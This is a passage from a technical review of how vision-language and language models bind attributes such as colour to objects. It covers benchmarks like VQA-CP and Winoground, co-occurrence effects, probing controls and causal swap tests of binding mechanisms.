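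Zhu and colleagues describe 91.38% as the first result above human performance on Winoground, but the human figure of 85.5% comes from a stricter measure. The participants also saw one image and one caption at a time, so they could not use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. Thrush and colleagues expected people to score substantially higher if they saw both images and both captions together.

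ColorSwap, which Zhu and colleagues also used, is closer to the cube-and-ball setting because its captions swap colour words. On the strict group measure, CLIP scored 12.0%, the small SigLIP 30.3% and GPT-4.1 91.1%. GPT-4.1 can evidently attach most of these colours to the right objects, so an auxiliary loss has little room to improve a model this good on ordinary colour swaps. It could still help smaller models, or help with pictures that contain many objects.

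### When the usual answer is wrong

Many of the questions about photographs in visual question answering (VQA) have a likely answer that can be guessed without seeing the photograph. According to *Counterfactual VQA* (2020), answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time on the first version of a popular VQA dataset. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right nearly 90% of the time, because people tend to ask about things they can see.

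Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged this collection and its successor, VQA v2, so that such habits would lower test accuracy. They grouped questions that began with the same words and had the same answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If "white" is a common answer to "what colour" questions in training, "black" may be more common in the test set. The rearranged sets are called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The table gives accuracy for models trained separately on the two versions.

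| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the type of question | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Network that receives only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Stacked Attention Network | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA competition | 59.7% | 36.3% |

A model that always gave the most common training answer scored 8.8% on VQA-CP, and it scored above zero only because annotators sometimes disagreed on the answer. A model that took its answers from the picture would score about as well on VQA-CP as on the original VQA split. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested newer networks pretrained on large collections of images and text, and their scores still dropped by at least 22% on VQA-CP.

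Success on VQA-CP is better evidence that a model uses the picture than that it binds concepts. If a photograph shows one black dog on a lawn, a model can answer "black" by choosing the most prominent colour that a dog could have. It would need to find the right dog only if the photograph showed several.

The reversal also creates a new shortcut. In the toy world, a model that always answers "blue" without looking at the scene scores 100% when every cube is blue. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed the same weakness in VQA-CP. They drew answers at random, giving the most weight to those that were rare in training. These guesses were right on 83.3% of the yes-or-no questions and 49.3% of the questions about numbers, both better than the best published methods. They were almost never right on the remaining questions, which have many possible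 answers.

Researchers can exploit this pattern without intending to. VQA-CP has no official validation set for choosing training settings, so most researchers used the test set, which favours settings that reverse the training answers. They then checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced and the loss of accuracy doesn't show. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both the VQA-CP test set and held-out questions that resemble the training data. When they blocked a standard model's highest-scoring answer, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 43.0% to 82.4% on the VQA-CP test set but fell from 79.5% to 44.1% on the held-out questions.

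VQA-CP, like CoGenT, is hard to use with current models. Its test questions come from the public training and validation sets of the original VQA collections, so a model trained on those sets may already have seen the answers.

### A new word from a few examples

An invented word avoids some of these problems, because no model has learned what usually goes with it. Suppose a model has already learned "cube", "ball" and "red". It is then given a few scenes with a green cube and a red ball, each with the sentence "the cube is dax". In the test, the scene has a green ball and a red cube, and the model has to complete "the dax one is the".

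A model that has only linked "dax" with the word "cube" will answer "cube" every time and score 0%. A model that has learned that "dax" means green, but registers only which features are in the scene, can't tell which object is green and will score 50% if it guesses evenly. A model that also binds features to objects will score 100%. The green object must change shape between the examples and the test scenes, because otherwise the first model would also score 100%.

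If the model already has a word for green, it could still learn that "dax" is a synonym and reuse the binding it acquired for "green". The test would then show that the binding extends to a new word, but not that the few examples taught the binding. If the test uses real words, earlier training text may also have contained them, as was probably the case for OctoBERT's held-back words.

### Sorting the results by PMI

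All of these tests divide examples into usual and unusual ones. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured the whole range from usual to unusual. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and kept the 21,718 that occurred more than 10,000 times. They calculated the PMI for each pair of words, whereas the study of grounding information gain used raw counts.

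In the toy world, red cubes have a high PMI and blue cubes have a low PMI. A model that always answers "red" is therefore much more accurate at the high PMI than at the low one, while a model that binds is equally accurate at both.

To build GenPairs, a test set for CLIP, Qu and Xie paired everyday concepts with categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They chose 200,000 pairs with a wide range of PMI, including some that never occurred together in LAION-400M. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator made an image from the caption, and CLIP had to identify the ImageNet category. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

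The gap is a better guide than the correlation to the size of the effect. CLIP is either right or wrong about each picture, so a correlation of 0.97 with such a modest gap must come from averaging over many pictures with similar PMI. The correlation shows a regular trend in those averages, but it doesn't show that PMI decides the outcome for each picture. Averaging the PMI over all the concepts in a caption gave a correlation of 0.99 and a gap of 18 points. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four CLIP models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

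Qu and Xie then looked for the same effect in photographs and in LLaVA-1.5, which gets its image features from CLIP. They trained one version of LLaVA using a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, so they could relate its errors to known training data. The standard version uses OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are not public.

| Model | Test | Correlation with PMI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
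| CLIP | Generated pictures | 0.97 | 14 |
| CLIP | Photographs with another object pasted in | 0.75 | 10 |
| LLaVA with LAION CLIP | Questions about text in images | 0.70 | 15 |
| LLaVA with LAION CLIP | VQA v2, open questions | 0.62 | 15 |
| LLaVA with LAION CLIP | VQA v2, yes-or-no questions | 0.80 | 4 |
| LLaVA with OpenAI CLIP | Questions about text in images | 0.76 | 10 |
| LLaVA with OpenAI CLIP | VQA v2, open questions | 0.73 | 13 |

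The PMI values from LAION-400M predicted the standard version's errors about as well, which suggests that different web collections have similar co-occurrence patterns.

LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" more often when the concepts in a question had a higher PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. But they measured it only on questions whose correct answer was "yes", where a model that recognises common combinations better would produce the same trend. The same rise on questions whose correct answer is "no" would confirm the bias, because the extra "yes" answers would be errors.

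Lower accuracy on rare pairs can have causes other than reliance on co-occurrence. The image generator was trained on a similar mix of pictures and may draw unusual scenes less clearly, a limitation that Qu and Xie acknowledge. In the VQA tests, questions about unusual combinations may simply be harder. The tests with pasted objects partly address both concerns because the main object and its photograph stay the same while the companion changes. But CLIP only has to identify what is present, so the results show that an unusual companion makes an object harder to recognise, not whether CLIP would assign one object's colour to the other.

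Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, which reduced the gap on new photographs of this kind from 10 points to 1. On GenPairs, however, accuracy depended on PMI almost as much as it did after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. They suggest that the two collections test different aspects of the model. A pasted object covers at most a tenth of the picture and doesn't blend into the scene, so CLIP may have learned to ignore things that look pasted. If a loss removes the effect of PMI on one set of images, researchers should therefore test the model on a second set, made in a different way, before concluding that the loss has taught a more general skill.

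### Tests that need neither the image nor the word

Many benchmarks ask a model to choose between an image's correct caption and an altered one. For a picture of a man holding an umbrella, the altered caption might be "an umbrella holding a man". That caption is absurd, so a model could choose correctly without seeing the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found biases in all the benchmarks of this type that they examined. Models without access to the image even did better than the best vision-language models. For their replacement benchmark, they used a large language model to write fluent, sensible altered captions, then removed examples to reduce the remaining biases. When they retested existing models, they found that earlier reports had greatly overestimated the benefit of training methods meant to teach composition.

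SugarCrepe still has only one image for each pair of captions, so a stronger language model might find clues that the filter missed. Winoground prevents this by using two images for each pair, with each caption correct for one of them. A model that always picks the more plausible caption gets one image right and the other wrong, so its text score is zero.

A phrase that describes an object in a photograph can have the opposite weakness, because the model needs the picture but not the whole phrase. If the photograph contains only one dog, "the brown dog" and "the dog" lead to the same box, so a model can ignore "brown" and still get the right answer. Thrush and colleagues show an example with ViLT, a vision-language model whose word-to-region scores highlighted a brown dog just as strongly when the text contained "white dog". As with box targets in training, the phrase tests binding only if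 the picture also contains a dog of another colour. If the annotators usually described the largest object, a model might find the box without reading the phrase. Rerunning the test without the phrase, or without only its adjectives, would reveal both shortcuts.

In *SAGE* (2026), a test of verbs, three models ranked ten images for a caption and put the correct image first 91% to 92% of the time. They still scored above 90% when the researchers neutralised the tested verb, because the correct image was the photograph that originally came with the caption, and the other words were enough to identify it. The researchers then replaced it with a different photograph that showed the same sense of the verb. Without the verb's information, all three models fell to about 40%, and the stronger models now benefited more from having the verb. But 40% is still four times what guessing would give, so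 a score on the revised test is meaningful only in comparison with the score without the verb.

### Right, wrong and random regions

A good test alone does not show why an auxiliary loss helped. The most instructive control experiment is in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020). It studied HINT and SCR, two extra losses that make a model's answer more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. Both improved accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points, which researchers had attributed to better grounding. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions.

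| Regions used as targets | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None, without the extra loss | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions that people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions that people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changed in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between training with the right regions and the wrong ones were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses work by making the model forget the usual answers, which helps on a test that reverses them. Two results support this. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. A loss that used no regions, and only pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the data, reached 48.9% on the reversed test.

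*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) objects that such experiments include many questions for which the model's image features lack the relevant information. The labels can also be wrong. In GQA, another dataset, a common method of marking relevant objects by location selected an average of 5.4 per question, although only 2.6 matched by meaning. Poor features and labels could explain why the right regions helped no more than the wrong ones, but not why random regions helped as much as they did.

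### An experiment with four kinds of label

The toy world allows a stricter version of this control. The design here is hypothetical. Every model sees scenes in which 90% of the cubes are red, and reads the same small number of completed sentences, too few to change its initial even guess between "red" and "blue". The auxiliary loss covers many more scenes and trains the model to predict, at the word "cube" or "ball", the colour of the object that the word refers to. There are four versions of the training:

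- One model has no auxiliary loss.
- One model receives the true labels.
- One model receives labels shuffled among scenes within each word. A label for "cube" always moves to "cube" in another scene, so the word keeps its 90% share of "red".
- One model receives "red" or "blue" at random, with equal probability.

The two labels of a scene should be shuffled as a pair, or some scenes would end up with two red objects. Shuffling them this way preserves everything about how words and colours go together and removes only the link to the particular scene. By chance, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the shuffled labels will still match the actual scene. These chance matches don't help a model to bind, because 90% of the labels for "cube" are "red" whichever scene it sees.

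The next table shows the percentage accuracy that four hypotheses predict for completing "the cube is". Each cell gives the predicted accuracies for scenes with 90% red cubes, balanced scenes, and scenes in which every cube is blue.

| What the auxiliary loss does | No auxiliary loss | True labels | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches binding if the labels allow it | 50 / 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 90 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
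| Teaches only which colours go with which words | 50 / 50 / 50 | 90 / 50 / 0 | 90 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Speeds up learning the usual colours from text, whatever the labels | 50 / 50 / 50 | 90 / 50 / 0 | 90 / 50 / 0 | 90 / 50 / 0 |
| Has no effect on the text predictions | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |

The difference between true and shuffled labels measures the contribution of binding, the difference between shuffled and random labels measures that of co-occurrence, and the difference between random labels and no auxiliary loss measures the effect of adding any second loss. On scenes that resemble the training data, true labels beat random ones by 50 points under the binding hypothesis and by 40 under the co-occurrence hypothesis. Without the shuffled labels and the other test scenes, a researcher could easily confuse the two hypotheses.

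Most published controls correspond to the random labels. Tan and Bansal shuffled their photographs within each batch, which gives words other words' photographs and so also breaks the association between word and picture. Conceptizer's control likewise took its randomised synonyms from other words. Co-occurrence alone could therefore explain why true labels outperform controls of this kind.

After longer training on text, the model without an auxiliary loss would always answer "red" and score 90%, 50% and 0%. If random labels made it guess evenly instead, its score on the reversed scenes would rise from 0% to 50%, much as the wrong regions raised accuracy on VQA-CP. Its score on the balanced scenes would stay at 50%, so the balanced scenes are the safest main measure.

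A model could score 100% on all three sets by memorising an answer for each of the world's two scenes. More colours and shapes would prevent this. With four of each, the researchers could withhold four of the sixteen kinds of object so that every colour and every shape still appears in three combinations during training. A model that had memorised whole scenes would have no stored answer for a withheld object, but one that had learned to attach any colour to any shape could still name the object's colour.

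## How can one check that the model uses the binding?

Balanced and reversed scenes test whether a model's answers follow the scene, but not whether those answers depend on the information that an auxiliary loss added. The output of the auxiliary head, the part of the model that predicts the auxiliary target, doesn't show this either. If the head names the cube's colour correctly on balanced scenes, the vectors it reads must contain that colour, but the layers that predict the next word may not use it.

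The auxiliary head may read a copy of a fact that next-token prediction doesn't use, as in this example adapted from Jiang's *Refit the Probe* (2026). Suppose a model records the same fact y twice, in the vector h = (y, y). The auxiliary head reads the first number, and next-token prediction reads the second. Both outputs are correct, but changing the first number would change only the head's output.

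### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. High accuracy may mean that the vectors encode the property, or that the probe learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell these apart. To test a part-of-speech probe, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

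Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo's vectors encode.

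Later work questioned the measure. *Control tasks* rely on the assumption that the random labels can't come from the vectors, but a probe can easily learn a word's label if the vector identifies the word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task. This suggested that the probe was unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure based on description length, which doesn't require the same tuning of the probe.

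Control tasks are also a poor test of binding when there are few words. In the world of cubes and balls, any probe could memorise one random colour for "cube" and another for "ball". Its control accuracy would then be 100%, so its selectivity would be zero even if it read each object's real colour perfectly. Balanced scenes are a better check for probes, as they are for a model's answers.

An auxiliary head resembles a probe, except that the loss adjusts the model's vectors along with the head until the head succeeds. Good results on new scenes show that this training generalised, but they aren't independent evidence about how the model predicts text. A new probe trained on the same vectors has the same problem, since it would find the information that the auxiliary loss put there.

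A simple way to check whether a vision-language model's answers depend on the image is to replace the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% on questions about which object was in front, but 50% with a grey image and 48.5% with a mismatched one, so its answers evidently depended on the image. To find out which internal state they depended on, researchers have to change that state.

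### The swap test

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, developed such a test for text. In their main task, a passage might state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it marks each name and its country with a shared label, which they call a binding ID. The label takes the form of vectors added to the content of each word:

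Z(Alice) = f(Alice) + b_name(0), Z(France) = f(France) + b_country(0)

Z(Bob) = f(Bob) + b_name(1), Z(Thailand) = f(Thailand) + b_country(1)

To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with label 1. The test exchanges the labels and leaves the content alone:

1. Run the model on many passages and subtract the average vector of the first country from that of the second. The content averages out, which leaves Δ = b_country(1) − b_country(0).
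2. Run the model on a new passage and save its internal vectors.
3. Add Δ to the vector for France and subtract it from the vector for Thailand.
4. Hold the passage's other vectors fixed and ask where Alice lives. If the labels carry the binding, the answer should change from Paris to Bangkok.
5. Exchange the labels of the names instead, and then those of the names and countries together. The double exchange should restore the original answers.
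6. Repeat the exchanges with random vectors of the same length.

The table shows the results for a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the original passage.

| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – | – |
| Countries | 0% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
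| Names | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

A score near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's country. If the exchange had only damaged the vectors, the model would have had to guess between the two countries and would have scored about 50%. The recovery after the double exchange is further evidence that the vectors act as matching labels.

The labels also worked across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels from passages with three pairs and substituted labels from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 31% for random vectors. The mechanism was clearer in larger models, but in one question-answering task the model bound words in another way, so a failed swap of binding IDs doesn't show that a model can't bind.

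### Swapping objects in pictures

*Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) extended the test to images with its Shapes task. The model might receive a picture of a green sphere and a red cube, along with a statement that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. To answer what the sphere contains, it has to find the sphere's colour in the picture and use it to find the item in the text.

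In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, exchanging the labels at the two objects' image patches lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% for one object and 5% for the other. Exchanging the items' labels had the same effect, and exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 95%. Random vectors had no effect. Exchanging the labels of the colour words in the text also had no effect, as Saravanan and colleagues had predicted, because the object and its item still had matching labels. The model had evidently linked the object and its item before processing the question.

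The pictures contained only two objects in fixed positions. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, argue that grounding is trivial in such simple images. They studied pictures with visible labels that also appear in the prompt. In their causal test, each picture had four rows, each with one object and a symbol such as "&" or "@". They took the internal vectors of two objects from one picture and inserted them into another with their rows swapped. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is in row @?"

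Without the swap, the model always named the object beside the symbol. With the swap, it did so 2% of the time, and 98% of the time it named the object that had been beside that symbol in the source picture. The object's vectors therefore carried a link to the symbol. Hasani and colleagues call this link a grounding ID. The pictures in this test were also simple. The swap moved each object's colour and shape together, so the test shows that the model binds "red circle" to "@", but not how it binds "red" to "circle".

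Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, used photographs of everyday scenes. They averaged the vectors of object words over many objects to find the part that depends on location, which they call a spatial ID. They then changed this part when the model was asked whether one object was to the left or right of another. This reversed a median of about 64% of answers across 11 models. Random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general.

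### Binding by position or by content

Labels that follow the order of the pairs work well for two objects, but may fail for twenty. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses pairs of passages to test how a model retrieves an answer from a longer list. In a short example, the original passage states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other passage, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers take the vector at the end of the second question and insert it at the end of the first. The model's answer then depends on what that vector contains.

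| What the inserted vector contains | Answer in the original passage |
|---|---|
| The position of Ann's pair, which is second | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. "Positional" refers to a pair's place in the list. This need not conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving a word's vector to another place in the text hardly changed the answers, because the vector can encode its pair's number, which then moves with it. The reflexive mechanism is needed for questions such as "Who loves tea?" because the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so the vector for "Tim" can't contain "tea".

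In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answers at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle, where the models relied more on content and pointers. The researchers built a formula that combines all three mechanisms and compared its predicted probabilities with those of a small Gemma model. The similarity was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by assigning every answer the same probability.

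A model that numbers its objects can pass a swap test with two objects and still fail when there are many. Tests of an auxiliary loss should therefore include longer lists than those in training, with questions about objects in the middle of the list.

### How training on images changed the mechanism

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that training can change which mechanism a model uses. They trained a twelve-layer Transformer on text that lists coloured shapes and then assigns an item to each shape. For example, a passage might list a red circle and a green triangle, then assign item A to the circle and item B to the triangle. The model must then name the red shape's item. It answered perfectly with up to eight shapes, the most it had seen in training, but averaged 37.2% accuracy with more.

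Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of 20% pictures and 80% text, still using no more than eight shapes. In text-only tests with more shapes, accuracy rose to 69.5%.

One possible reason is that a picture takes up many more token positions than a short list. To test this, the researchers spread the text over more positions by inserting noise tokens that the model couldn't attend to. The table gives average accuracy for more than eight shapes, with standard errors.

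| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% ± 4.0 |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% ± 6.8 |
| Text, then pictures and text | 69.5% ± 3.3 |
| Text, then pictures and text with noise tokens | 83.6% ± 2.1 |

Noise tokens alone produced more than half of the gain. The remaining 12 points are about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are independent, so this comparison is weak evidence that pictures help more than longer text.

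The internal tests showed a clearer difference. Buzeta and colleagues used the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and found that the text-only model relied almost exclusively on position in its last layer, while the model trained on pictures mostly matched content. With noise tokens alone, the model still relied mainly on position. Their explanation is that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help predict the answer.

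Released models showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. In the Qwen3 pair, the ratio of content-based to positional retrieval was 2.46 with image training and 1.82 without. The earlier Qwen2 pair differed less in this ratio (1.50 and 1.38). On the harder retrieval task, the two Qwen2 models scored almost the same (30.8% and 30.6%). The training of the models in each pair may also have differed in ways unrelated to images.

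Buzeta and colleagues changed the training data but did not add a loss that specifies the referent. A model trained with an auxiliary loss therefore has to be compared with one trained on the same images without it.

### Changing what the auxiliary head reads

The most direct test of an auxiliary loss is to change the state that its head reads so that the head predicts a different referent, and then measure whether the next-token probabilities change to match. For the cubes and balls, the test could work as follows.

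1. Take a scene with a red cube and a blue ball, and the same scene with the colours exchanged. Check that this exchange changes both the head's output and the next word after "the cube is".
2. Save the vectors that the head reads in each scene, and subtract the first scene's from the second's to get the difference d.
3. If the head is linear, split d into d_read, which lies in the directions that affect the head's output, and d_rest, which has no effect on that output.
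4. Add d_read to the vectors of the first scene. Confirm that the head now reports a blue cube and a red ball, then run the later layers and record the probability of "red" after "the cube is".
5. Repeat with d_rest, and with random vectors as long as d_read.

Kang and colleagues used a measure that suits this test. If p is the original probability of the correct word, p_scene its probability after the real change of scene and p_edit its probability after the internal change, then

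Share of the effect = (p − p_edit) / (p − p_scene)

If the probability of "red" is 0.9 in the original scene, 0.1 in the exchanged scene and 0.7 after the edit, the share is 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%.

The difference is split because replacing the whole vector would change every copy of the colour it contains, and the next word might then depend on a copy that the head doesn't read. If d_read changes the next word, that is evidence, though not conclusive, that next-token prediction uses what the auxiliary loss trained. An edit can also act through a path that is normally inactive, as Makelov and colleagues found in work that Jiang cites. The comparison model without the auxiliary loss should be given the same test, with a probe in place of the head, because it may already use the same information.

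The right place for the edit depends on the design.

| Design | What the auxiliary loss scores | Can an edit there change the text? |
|---|---|---|
| State decoder of Li, Nye and Andreas | Facts written from the encoder's vectors | Yes, because the text decoder reads the same vectors |
| VIRAL | Image vectors in a middle layer | Yes, through later layers, but the targets are visual features, not words |
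| Lens and angular losses | Image vectors in the last layer | No, because text prediction doesn't read them |
| Conceptizer | Concept probabilities computed from next-token probabilities | There is no separate state to edit |

For the lens and angular losses, a researcher would have to edit an earlier layer until the last layer's patches matched another word.

None of the papers behind these four designs appears to report the full test. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's patch replacements show only that the patches matter, not that the answer follows a new referent. Steerling-8B's exact concept contributions don't test binding, because a concept such as "red" doesn't specify an object. Wu and colleagues disabled aggregate heads in small models and found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5, but left causal tests at that scale to future work.

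*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies a related test to models that compute a series of internal vectors about an image before they answer. The paper replaces those vectors while keeping the rest of the context fixed, to see whether the answer depends on them. It also edits the images so that the correct answer changes. The existing method's answers changed 68 to 81 percentage points less often than the correct answers did.

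### What a null result could mean

If an edit changes the head's output but not the text, the model may not use the state that the head reads, or the edit may have missed another copy of the information. Jiang showed how easily an edit can miss a copy in models trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. After he deleted the direction that a probe used, a newly trained probe usually recovered the original accuracy. In one pretrained model, the deletion lowered task accuracy by only 0.02%, which would normally suggest that the model didn't need the information. He then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance, and the model lost almost all of its accuracy.

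After an edit makes the head report a blue cube, researchers can train a new probe on the d_rest part of the vectors. If the probe still finds the original colour there, next-token prediction may be using that copy. Removing many directions can damage the model by itself, so researchers should compare any larger edit with random changes to the same number of directions. A linear probe may miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

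The edit may also have no effect because it is made in too late a layer. When Kang and colleagues exchanged vectors between a picture and its mirror image, changes to the image patches had a strong effect in early layers but little in later ones. Changes to the object words mattered only in a narrow band of middle layers. So if an edit in one layer has no effect, the model may still have used the information in an earlier one. To find the right layer, researchers can replace the full vectors with those from the exchanged scene and check in which layers this changes the next word. If d_read has no effect there while d_rest does, the text depends on information that the auxiliary head doesn't read.

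## How can an auxiliary loss be met without binding, or ignored?

A model can predict its auxiliary targets well and still complete sentences as if it had never been trained on those targets. Sometimes this happens because the targets can be predicted without binding. In other cases the model learns to bind, but next-token training does little to make it use what it learned, because binding barely lowers the main loss.

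### How little binding saves the main loss

In the world of cubes and balls, a model that ignores the scene does best by giving "red" a probability of 0.9 after "the cube is". Its average loss on the colour word is then

H(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

A model that binds perfectly has zero loss on that word, so binding lowers the loss by 0.469 bits. If 99% of the cubes were red, binding would lower it by only 0.081 bits, so a model gains less from using the scene when the association is stronger.

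Colour words are also rare. If one token in 200 is a colour word, binding lowers the loss by 0.0023 bits per token with a 90% association and by 0.0004 with a 99% association. A reduction of 0.0023 bits would lower a perplexity of 17.85 to about 17.82. A model may still learn to bind from text, since large models learn many regularities that each lower the loss very little, and GPT-4.1 assigned most colours correctly on ColorSwap. But a small model, or one fine-tuned only briefly, may well use its capacity for regularities that lower the loss more.

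Researchers can raise the incentive in several ways. In the table, we assume that any auxiliary loss requires the model to predict the object's colour at every colour word.

| Training | Saving from binding, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss, 99% red cubes | 0.0004 |
| Next-token loss, 90% red cubes | 0.0023 |
| Next-token loss, balanced scenes | 0.0050 |
| 90% red cubes, each colour word counted ten times | 0.0234 |
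| 90% red cubes, auxiliary loss with λ = 0.6 averaged over all tokens | 0.0038 |
| 90% red cubes, auxiliary loss with λ = 0.6 averaged over colour words | 0.2837 |

The last two rows have the same λ but differ by a factor of about 75, so λ means little unless researchers also report how they average the loss. Nearly all of the saving in the last row comes from the auxiliary loss, which rewards binding in the vectors that the auxiliary head reads. The reward for carrying the colour through to the text is still 0.0023 bits per token.

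Counting colour words ten times in the loss increases the benefit of binding, but "red" remains a good guess for cubes. Balanced scenes remove the advantage of guessing. Counting every scene with a blue cube nine times has the same effect, because it gives red-cube and blue-cube scenes equal total weight. But when the cube isn't shown, a model trained on balanced scenes would give "red" and "blue" equal probability. Its loss on ordinary text would then be 1 bit per colour word, compared with 0.469 bits for a model that had learned how often cubes are each colour.

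### Targets that the text gives away

An auxiliary loss can't teach a model to use the scene if the text already determines the target. To check this, researchers can measure the entropy of the target T given the text X. That entropy is the most that any scene could contribute. It isn't a sufficient test, because a random target also has high entropy, so they should subtract what remains uncertain once the scene S is known:

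I(T; S | X) = H(T | X) − H(T | X, S)

The table applies this to several possible targets at the word "cube".

| Target | Entropy given the text | Entropy given text and scene | Contribution of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| This cube's colour | 0.469 bits | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| This cube's colour, after the text has called it red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed photograph for the word "cube" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
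| The set of colours in the scene | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" or "blue" at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

With real data, researchers can estimate both entropies by training one predictor on the text and another on the text and scene, then comparing their losses on new examples. The text predictor has to be strong, because a weak one makes avoidable errors that can be mistaken for information only the scene could supply. In photographs, knowing which features are present can narrow down the answer without binding, so researchers should also give the text predictor a list of those features.

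Vokenization is a clear example of a training target determined by the text. Tan and Bansal chose each word's photograph using only the sentence, so any uncertainty about the target during training comes from the words that BERT's masking hides.

Next-token prediction in vision-language models has a milder form of the same problem, since the preceding words often determine much of a caption or answer. *Seeing the Image* (2024) compares each token's logit with and without the image, and gives more weight to the tokens whose logits change most. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) trains only on tokens that the image helps to predict. It keeps the other tokens in the input as context and doesn't apply this selection to text-only training data.

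Both methods could overlook the words that most need binding. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 after "the cube is", whatever the image shows. Removing or changing the image doesn't change that prediction, so the word seems not to depend on the image, and the methods leave it out. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the image's contribution with a model that already binds, or by using annotations to mark the relevant words.

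The comparison also assumes that a model's predictions without an image are sensible. *V-REX* (2026), a system that writes about veterinary X-rays, prepares for this by blanking the image embedding for one token in 32 during training. When it generates text, it computes each next-token distribution with and without the image, then adds a multiple of the difference to the distribution with the image. If "blue" has a probability of 0.3 with the image and 0.1 without it, and "red" has 0.7 and 0.9, adding twice the difference gives 0.7 for "blue" and 0.3 for "red". This can help when the image supports the right word but the language prior favours another. If the model hasn't bound the colour to the cube, though, the two distributions may not differ.

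### Next-sentence prediction and word overlap

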